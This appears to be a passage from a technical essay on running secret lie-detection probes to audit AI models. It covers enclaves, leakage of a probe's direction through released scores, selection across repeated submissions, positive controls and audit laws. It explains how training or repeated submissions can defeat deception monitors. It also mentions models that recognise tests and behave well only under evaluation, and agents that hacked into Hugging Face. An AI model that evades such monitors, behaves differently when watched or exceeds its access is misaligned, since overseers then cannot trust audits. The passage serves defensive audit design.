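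When the auditor tests several saved versions, the developer may also be tempted to release the one with the best score. Suppose ten versions all have a true recall of 50%, and the auditor tests each on 100 lies. The best of them will typically appear to have a recall of about 58%. If the developer releases that version because of its score, the score overstates the probe's recall, so the auditor has to measure it again on new replies.

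The auditor can keep test results from influencing training by waiting until the developer has committed to a final version, then testing versions saved at fixed intervals. These tests show when the probe's performance declined, but too late to stop the run. If early warning matters more, the auditor can use one probe for checks during training and keep another for the final audit. The second probe still needs its own before-and-after test, because changes made in response to the first probe may also affect the second.

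## Running the probe and reporting results without revealing it

Computing a probe's score takes both the activation, which comes from the developer's model, and the direction, which the auditor wants to hide. Whoever does the arithmetic therefore needs both. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside evaluation protect the evaluator's secrets especially badly. A probe auditor has three arrangements to choose from:

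| | Developer computes the scores | Auditor receives the activations | Both send inputs to a secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer see the direction? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the developer see the auditor's texts? | Yes | Yes, if it runs the model | No |
| Does the developer see individual scores? | Yes | No | Only if both sides agree to release them |
| Does the auditor see activations? | No | Yes | Only if both sides agree to release them |
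| Does the auditor have proof of which model ran? | No | No | Yes, if it trusts the hardware |

If the developer computes the probe's scores in the ordinary way, the auditor has to reveal the direction. Instead, as in an oblivious audit, the developer could compute each score using encrypted probe weights and return a result that only the auditor can decrypt. This would keep the direction hidden, but the developer would still see the texts and could still use activations from the wrong model.

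An auditor who receives the activations can run the probe without sharing its direction, and can try new probes later without asking the developer. But according to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers will not open a model's internal computations to outsiders because of the risk to trade secrets. The request can also reveal details of the probe. If an auditor asks only for the average activation at layer 14, the developer learns which layer and pooling the probe uses. Asking for every token at every layer avoids this but produces a lot of data. With 4,096 coordinates per activation at two bytes each, 10,000 replies of 500 tokens take up about 41 GB per layer, or 1.3 TB for a model with 32 layers.

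### An enclave run, step by step

In the third arrangement, an agreed program inside an enclave runs the probe, rather than either party. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the machine's operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, and debugging tools do not work inside it. Without debugging tools, nobody can read activations from outside, so the program has to read them.

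Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe similar procedures for running a private benchmark on a private model. Adapted to a probe, the run would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that loads a model, runs it on a set of texts, scores the activations and outputs a verdict. Both sides read this program, so the direction, layer, pooling rule and threshold should enter later as private data.
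2. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the agreed program, the machine records its hash. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed list is called an attestation.
3. Each side checks the attestation for itself. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the hashes must match the expected software, and the attestation must include a random number that the side has just sent, which rules out an old attestation. To find the expected hashes, either side can rebuild the software from its public source code.
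4. The attestation also contains an encryption key that the enclave has just generated. The developer uses it to send the weights, and the auditor uses it to send the probe and the texts. Only that enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program hashes the weights, runs the audit and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the audit code and the audit data to the result. The enclave then shuts down and its memory key disappears.

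The signed statement shows that weights with a certain hash produced the result, but not that customers are using the same weights. Schnabl and colleagues close this gap by running the product in an enclave too. That enclave looks up the audited hash in a public log, loads only weights that match it, and signs each reply so that the user can check it. A developer that serves its product from ordinary machines can't offer this proof.

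Hashing the probe also prevents the auditor from swapping it after seeing the result. But a developer that rebuilt the probe exactly could confirm its guess by comparing hashes. To prevent this, the auditor should add a long random number to the probe's file before the enclave hashes it.

Developers may not want to show all their code in the first step. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting either side redact parts of its code if the enclave verifies that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.

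### What the pilots tested

The earliest test across two organisations took place in 2024 and used no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's tests. With everybody on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. So people spent most of the time reading and approving code, and they would have far more code to approve in a probe audit of a large proprietary model.

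Two years later, in August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests that involved real secrets. Two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller proprietary models. They were AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used safety prompts that no model had processed before. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the replies either.

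*Double Blind Evals* reports several gaps in the pilot. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran, because Gemini's code depended on proprietary components that the engineers could not replace in time. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. According to the paper, a cloud provider and a hardware manufacturer would generally have to collude to break the guarantee, but in this pilot the cloud provider was also the developer under audit. An auditor who expects a developer to cheat would want a different company to host the enclave and verify the attestation.

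The cost depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's enclaves for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference matches the ratio without the enclave, but its prices give a ratio of about 48 with the enclave. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second, so 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours, against about 8 minutes on the GPU. The researchers expect GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

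They also had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit the enclave's memory. Compression reduces benchmark accuracy somewhat, but it matters more for a probe because it changes the activations. A direction fitted to the full model may work less well on the compressed one, so the auditor should fit and run the probe on the same version of the model.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

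None of these pilots read activations. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, did so in 2026 on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight GPUs and vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put the overhead of the enclave at 33–38%. They write for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform, so theirs is a vendor's account. It does break the overhead down in enough detail to check the explanation:

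| How the model runs | Time without an enclave | Time with an enclave | Overhead | Overhead for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, with recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Without recorded instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| Without recorded instructions, reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

(The times belong to another model, which the post leaves unnamed.)

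Generating one token takes hundreds of separate operations, which the main processor sends to the GPU. To save time, serving software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. Vllm-lens copies activations with small pieces of code that run between layers. A replayed recording skips that code, so vllm-lens has to turn recording off. An enclave encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU, which adds time to every separate instruction. Turning recording off adds 33.1% overhead even when no activations are read, so copying the activations accounts for only a few percentage points.

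*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) supports this explanation with measurements on newer chips. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and a token needed roughly 180 instructions, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds per token. A full recording reduces the 180 delays to one.

The percentages understate the total slowdown for an auditor because the runs they compare were all slow already. Turning recording off and reading activations made the unnamed model 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. The time rose from 0.445 seconds in normal serving to 2.168 seconds when reading activations in an enclave, a factor of 4.9.

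McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest leaving recording on for all layers except those the tool reads. A probe auditor might save more time by having the model write its reply with recording on, then process the prompt and finished reply in a single pass with recording off. The single pass gives the same activations apart from rounding. For a 500-token reply, it would need about 180 separate instructions instead of 90,000. At 12 microseconds each, the added time would fall from about 1.1 seconds to 2 milliseconds. This is a calculated estimate that an auditor would need to test.

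OpenMined, which now employs the researcher who ran Pour Demain's tests, concludes that the only remaining obstacle to deep audits is institutional design, not physics or economics. That conclusion is a little early, because the Gemini pilot protected real secrets but used only prompts and replies, and Pour Demain's figures measure speed. Running a secret probe on a proprietary model's activations would require both that protection and that speed, and both sides would have to approve unfamiliar code.

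### Trust in the hardware

Using an enclave requires trusting the chipmakers instead of the developer. If a manufacturer's secret keys leak, anyone who has them can forge attestations. The lowest layers of firmware are closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. GPUs add another closed system. *Blueprint, bootstrap and bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

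Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from timing or memory use, or by making two memory addresses point to the same place. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still describes it as useful as an extra layer of defence. For probes, this suggests combining an enclave with a contract that forbids the developer to extract the direction.

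Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties can run the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. This makes results harder to forge but makes the secret probe more likely to leak. Suppose there are three makes of enclave, each with an independent 5% chance of being broken. An auditor who requires all three results to agree can be deceived only if all three are broken, and the chance of that is about 0.01%. But if the auditor sends the secret probe to all three, there is a 14% chance that at least one leaks it. The auditor could instead run a less valuable probe on all three to check the hardware, and send the secret probe to only one.

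### What each result gives away

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, and exact scores on known activations gradually reveal the secret probe. If the probe has 4,096 coordinates, 4,097 such scores reveal it completely.

The probe can lose recall well before the developer has all 4,097 scores. Suppose the secret direction is the best one available, with a d′ of 3, and activations vary equally in every direction. After about 1,000 scores, the developer's best estimate has a cosine of about 0.5 with the secret direction and a d′ of 1.5. By the overlap formula, obfuscation along that estimate lowers the secret probe's d′ to 3 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to 47%. Real activations can be easier to exploit. Ying and colleagues found that theirs varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so a hundred or so exact scores might reveal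 most of what matters about the direction. The auditor therefore shouldn't assume that releasing fewer than 4,097 scores is safe.

These figures apply only when the developer knows which activation produced each score. If the probe runs in an enclave, the developer sees neither the texts nor the activations, so each score gives it an equation with unknown coefficients. It could still reward the model for a lower average score without solving for the probe direction.

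A pass or fail verdict reveals at most one bit, and less if the developer could predict the result. A verdict that was 90% likely to be a pass carries 0.47 bits on average. A score rounded to one of 100 values carries up to 6.6 bits. If the auditor also lists which of 1,000 replies the probe flagged, and the probe flags 1% of them, the list can carry about 80 bits and exposes the flagged replies.

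*Auditor in a box* proposes audits in which a language model inspects private data inside an enclave, and it applies this limit. A simple fixed program at the exit releases only one bit per run, whatever happens inside. The same filter would suit a probe. The auditor should also release the result at a fixed time, because its timing could otherwise carry extra information.

One bit reveals little about 4,096 unknown weights, but the developer may have much less than that to work out. If the auditor chose among 50 standard combinations of probe type and layer, six well-chosen tests could in principle identify the combination. Coarse results protect a probe for much longer if the auditor built it in an unusual way.

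### The reusable holdout

A developer that receives results can fit its model to the auditor's particular texts as well as to the probe. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses a version of this problem. A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside to check conclusions. If the analyst keeps revising the conclusions after checking them against the same holdout, the conclusions gradually fit its chance features and it is no longer a fair test.

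Their method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, and the program computes it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

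In a probe audit, the developer would ask how often the probe flags a given version's replies. The auditor would need one set of texts that the developer may know and another that it may not. Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and the probe flags 3% of replies to the known texts. If it flags 4% of replies to the hidden texts, the program returns 3%. If it flags 12% of them, the program might return 11.6%, and the developer learns that its good result on the known texts did not carry over to the hidden ones.

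Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the answers are close to the true population averages, even when each question depends on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as only a limited number exceed the threshold. This would protect an auditor from the mistake of the Japanese regulators, whose keyword searches looked clean because Meta had removed the bad results for those particular searches.

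However, the guarantee concerns the texts, and the population average it protects is an average of the probe's verdicts. If training lowers the probe's scores on every lie the model tells, the flagged share falls across the whole population, and Thresholdout reports that fall accurately even though the model lies as often as before. The noise also hides individual texts but not the probe's direction, because most answers are exact averages over the known texts. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of text that the auditor never sampled.

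### Repeated submissions

A dishonest developer can defeat an audit without learning the secret probe by submitting many versions of a model and releasing one that passes. If each version has a 10% chance of passing, ten submissions give a 65% chance of at least one pass, as calculated earlier. Ten verdicts reveal at most ten bits, so the developer may still know almost nothing about the direction when it releases the version that passed. Thresholdout helps only if that version passed because of the particular texts chosen for the audit. If its activations happen to score low on texts of every kind, it will pass on fresh texts too.

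Ten is a realistic number. *Double Blind Evals* cites a frontier lab that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the best one. The same calculation gives 94% for 27 versions.

The auditor can limit submissions, give coarse results, add noise or retire probes, but these measures do different jobs:

| Measure | Does it slow leakage of the direction? | Does it limit selection? |
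|---|---|---|
| Limiting submissions | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting only pass or fail | Yes | No |
| Adding noise to results | Yes, unless repeats average it out | No, and it can help a bad model |
| Retiring probes | Yes, if the new probe is different enough | No |

If the auditor allows more submissions, it has to make each test stricter. Suppose the verdict depends on an audit score that is normally distributed, with the same spread for honest and dishonest versions, and that a single test passes 90% of honest versions and 10% of dishonest ones. To keep a dishonest developer's overall chance at 10%, the auditor has to change the pass mark as follows:

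| Versions allowed | Chance that one dishonest version passes | Chance that one honest version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 77% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 27 | 0.4% | 46% |

An honest developer that uses all its attempts will still almost certainly pass, but one that submits a single version is penalized for attempts it never makes. A small limit on attempts, agreed in advance, is fairer. The auditor can enforce it with the enclave's signed statements, since each includes the hash of the weights tested. If every statement goes into a public log, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, the developer cannot show outsiders a pass while hiding its failures.

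Noise is a poor defence against selection. Suppose the auditor adds noise with the same standard deviation as the audit score and keeps the same pass mark. A dishonest version's chance of passing rises from 10% to 18%, and the chance that at least one of ten passes rises from 65% to 87%. The developer can also average out the noise, because the mean of 100 results for the same model has a tenth of the noise of a single result. The auditor could prevent exact repeats by returning the stored answer for any hash it has already seen, but changing a single weight produces a new hash. Noise therefore works only if the auditor also limits submissions.

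Retiring a probe after a set number of verdicts limits what the developer can learn about any one direction, and the auditor can publish a probe once it is retired. The replacement needs a substantially different direction. The same recipe applied to new examples gives almost the same direction, so a developer that had obfuscated the old probe would have obfuscated the new one too. The auditor therefore needs a stock of probes that differ in framing or in the kind of lie they cover. If it can build five good ones and uses one per release, the stock lasts for five releases.

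Using a new probe for every version does not reduce selection, because ten independent tests still give a bad model ten chances to pass. Using two probes on each version does help. If their errors are unrelated, a dishonest version passes both 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten dishonest versions passes both is under 10%. An honest version passes both 81% of the time. But the auditor then uses up its probes twice as fast, and if the two probes make the same errors, the second one adds nothing.

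## Judging a pass, a failure and a disputed result

### What a pass is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before the audit, that a model has some bad property, such as a habit of deceiving users, and that the audit wrongly fails 1% of clean models. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model has the property even though it passed is

0.1 × (1 − r) / (0.1 × (1 − r) + 0.9 × 0.99)

where r is the audit's recall, here the share of models with the property that it fails. A similar calculation gives the chance after a failure:

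| Recall | Chance of the property after a pass | Chance of the property after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 89% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

At 75% recall, a pass lowers the probability from 10% to 2.7%. If training has reduced recall to 10%, the same pass lowers it only to 9.2%. Hiding the direction removes one cause of low recall, but the auditor still has to measure recall on the audited model.

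The table is about whole models, but a probe's recall on single replies can be quite different. Suppose a dishonest model lies in 50 of 1,000 test replies, the probe flags 1% of honest replies, and the auditor fails any model with 19 or more flags. An honest model then fails a little under 1% of the time. A probe that catches 75% of lies flags about 47 of the dishonest model's replies, so the model almost always fails. A probe that catches 10% flags about 14, and the model fails roughly one time in seven.

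Testing more replies can partly make up for damage to a probe. With 10,000 replies and a pass mark of 125 flags, the probe that catches 10% of lies would fail the dishonest model about 96% of the time. But the auditor would need to know the false-positive rate very precisely, because if the true rate were 1.3% instead of 1%, most honest models would fail too.

### Showing recall on the audited model

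The most direct check is a positive control, a copy of the audited model in which the auditor has planted the property, for example by fine-tuning it to deceive in certain situations. The auditor audits the copy in exactly the same way as the original. If ten planted copies all fail the audit, the auditor can be 95% confident that recall on such copies is at least 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. With three copies, the lower bound is only 37%, and showing that recall is at least 95% takes 59 copies. These figures assume that the copies are independent, but ten copies made by one recipe may provide little more evidence than one.

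Success on planted copies may not carry over to a property that arose in training. Fine-tuning on one kind of lie can give the model a single strong cue that any reasonable probe will find, whereas deception that develops as a side effect of rewards may depend on many weak cues. Anthropic reported near-perfect detection of its sleeper agents but left open whether the result would carry over to deception that arose in training.

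The result can also depend on when the auditor plants the property, which is usually after the developer has finished training. If that training suppressed the signal of the model's original lies, newly planted lies may still produce a strong signal, and the probe would then catch them but miss the original ones. A harder test is to plant the property in an early version of the model and then apply the developer's training to it. This requires another training run, which may remove the property, so the auditor has to check that the final model still shows the property in its behaviour before treating a miss as a failure of the probe.

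A pass is weaker evidence if the auditor doubts that recall on planted copies carries over to natural properties. Suppose the audit catches 90% of planted copies, but the auditor thinks its recall on a natural property is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average is 50%, so a pass leaves a 5.3% chance that the property is present. If recall were known to be 90%, that chance would be 1.1%.

Fresh labelled replies from the audited model avoid some of these problems, because nobody has altered the model. But the auditor can label a lie only after detecting it by other means. The auditor most needs a probe for the lies those other means miss, and recall on them could be lower than on the labelled ones.

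Behavioural tests add a different kind of evidence. They don't use activations, so activation obfuscation can't directly affect them. Suppose a behavioural test catches half of dishonest models and wrongly fails 5% of honest ones. If its errors are unrelated to the probe's, passing both lowers the 9.2% to 5.0% and the 2.7% to 1.5%. But the model may behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this evaluation awareness among the limitations of testing only a finished model.

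### When a model fails

How strongly a failure indicates the property depends largely on the false-positive rate, which hardly affects the interpretation of a pass. At 75% recall, a failure raises the probability of the property from 10% to 89% if the audit wrongly fails 1% of clean models, but only to about 62% if it wrongly fails 5%. A developer that suspects an error can't inspect a secret probe to check whether, for instance, it flags fiction as lying.

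The auditor will also struggle to prove a 1% false-positive rate for whole models. If ten models known to be clean all pass, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 26%. At that rate, a failure would leave the probability at only 24%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 clean models, all of them passing. In practice, the auditor has to infer the rate from single replies and assume that the audited model's honest replies resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

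A developer can challenge a failure without seeing the direction. It can ask for the probe's false-positive rate on new honest replies from the audited model, labelled by someone both sides accept. If the probe flags 4% of them instead of 1%, that may explain the failure. The developer can also ask to see the flagged replies, to show that a statement was true or that the model didn't know it was false. The auditor can't reuse those texts after showing them to the developer.

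The parties should agree beforehand on who rules on a challenge and how many retests the developer may request. Otherwise the developer could keep disputing failures until it passed a retest.

A second auditor may also reach the opposite verdict. Suppose one audit fails the model and another passes it, both have 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are unrelated. The probability that the model has the property is then 68%, because a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. If the audit that failed the model has a 5% false-positive rate instead, the probability falls to 30%. The two sides would do better to measure that audit's false-positive rate than to count verdicts.

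### Committing to a probe before the audit

The public can't check a secret probe either. An auditor that wanted a particular verdict could change the direction or threshold after seeing the scores. Hashing the probe, as in an enclave run, rules this out if the auditor publishes the hash before the audit. The hashed file should contain the random number, direction, constant, layer, pooling method, threshold, test texts and pass mark. When the auditor retires the probe, it publishes the file so that anyone can recompute the hash and, if it matches, know that the auditor didn't change the probe.

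A hash doesn't prove that the probe is valid, since a random direction can be hashed too. Nor does it prove that the developer never saw the file or that the auditor committed to only one probe. Suppose an auditor publishes hashes of 20 useless probes, each with an independent 1% chance of failing an honest model. There is an 18% chance that at least one fails it, and an auditor that wanted a failure could reveal only that one. Getting a pass would be even easier, because useless probes pass almost every model. A public log should therefore list every commitment made for an audit, and the auditor should eventually reveal all the probes.

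A second auditor can check whether a result is valid while the probe is still secret. Under a confidentiality agreement, the reviewer can check the labels, repeat the positive controls and independently measure the false-positive rate. If the two auditors' findings match, the first auditor's results are reproducible, but both auditors may still have made the same error, such as ignoring the same kind of lie. Sharing the probe also gives one more party the chance to leak it.

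Publishing a retired probe lets anyone examine the method, but too late to affect the original decision. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the training data and try the method on open-weight models. They can't reproduce the verdict without the audited model's activations, so the developer would have to keep the exact weights and let someone rerun the test. Publication also shows developers how the probe was made, which makes any similar probe the auditor still has less useful.

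### Evidence from training records

Training records are useful even if nothing about the probe is secret. They include the code that computed rewards, the rules that filtered the training data and the scores the developer used to choose between versions. With complete records, an auditor can list every probe and monitor that entered rewards, data filtering or model selection. If a published probe isn't on the list, outsiders can verify that it was held out without relying on the developer's claim. If the list includes the developer's own deception monitor, the auditor knows which control run to request and which directions its secret probe should avoid.

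Records can also change what an existing pass means. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained against a monitor, which would have cut the audit's recall from 75% to 10%. After a pass, the chance that the model has the property is 6.1%. That chance falls to 2.7% if the records rule out such training and rises to 9.2% if they confirm it.

The records need to cover all of development. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version could not have caught incidents like the one in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its reason is that the problem arose much earlier in development.

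Developers may not want to hand over their reward code. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes a way to examine private code without disclosing it. A language model runs in a secure enclave and reads the owner's files, while an outside party asks it questions. The model can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer therefore carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. An auditor could ask whether any reward function uses a deception monitor's score.

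The system also records what the model examined. The owner hashes every file, then hashes the list of those hashes. For each request from the model, the system combines the request and the reply with the previous hash to make a new one. Changing any step would change every later hash, so neither side can alter the record undetected. Rowstron tested a prototype on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, checking five properties of each, such as whether the code implemented the system the paper described. The prototype could distinguish the right code from deliberately mismatched code.

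The hashes establish what the model read, but not that it judged correctly. The owner could hide instructions in a file telling the model to ignore problems. Rowstron accepts that the design can't prevent this and relies on the record to expose it afterwards. However, only the owner can decrypt the detailed record. In a dispute, the auditor would need the developer, or a court, to release any evidence that the developer manipulated the model.

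The developer could also leave files out. If it never submitted the folder containing the reward code, every answer could be correct and still mislead the auditor. People with broad access to the company's systems and employees who know how the training was done have a better chance of noticing the missing files.

However, employees may hesitate to speak. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

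### Who chooses, pays for and sees the test

Illinois and California passed three laws on AI audits in 2026. None of their audit provisions addresses tests that the auditor keeps secret from the developer, and some could make such tests harder to run.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, including whether it follows its own published safety framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model directly.

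The developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials and may insist on review at its premises. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to work out such restrictions early and put them in their contracts with auditors. An auditor who can't take activations away would have to bring the probe to the developer's site or use an enclave. The audit report must describe the methodology. The developer receives the report and may redact its own trade secrets before publishing it, but the Act gives the auditor no similar power to protect a probe.

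California's AB 1405 conflicts more directly with keeping the direction secret. From 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor who checks compliance with state law must give the audited company the results and "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of those results". For a probe audit, that could mean the direction and the individual scores. An auditor might argue that measured recall, the false-positive rate and a hash are enough, but the law doesn't settle this. The rule probably wouldn't cover a probe audit that a company commissions voluntarily.

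AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work for a company. An auditor who designed a probe for the developer to use in training therefore couldn't audit that probe, though the law may allow the same auditor to test the model with a different one.

A companion law, SB 813, could let someone other than the developer check an auditor's methods. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California will designate expert verification organisations, which must tell a state agency in their applications which metrics and methods they propose to use. They may redact trade secrets from their later annual reports. The agency could therefore learn about a method that the developer hasn't seen, although the law doesn't expressly make applications confidential. The assessed company may pay the organisation at market rates, and developers don't have to hire one.

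The companies' voluntary commitments give some auditors more freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly.

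This access is better suited to inspecting training records than to running a secret probe. Clubic reports that METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, so Anthropic could probably read a probe direction stored there. Anthropic also withholds details of its models' architecture by default, and an auditor needs some of those details to choose which layer to probe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, but thezvi argues that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of it.

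Funding for evaluators remains unsettled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while nonprofits in planned pilots would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

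Even an auditor that takes no fee may depend on the developer for computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Positive controls and repeated training runs could cost far more for a large model. If the developer can decline to fund them after seeing an early result, it can limit how much anyone learns about the probe's recall. The contract should fix that budget before the audit starts and state that the developer will see the measured recall, the false-positive rate and the hash, but not the direction.
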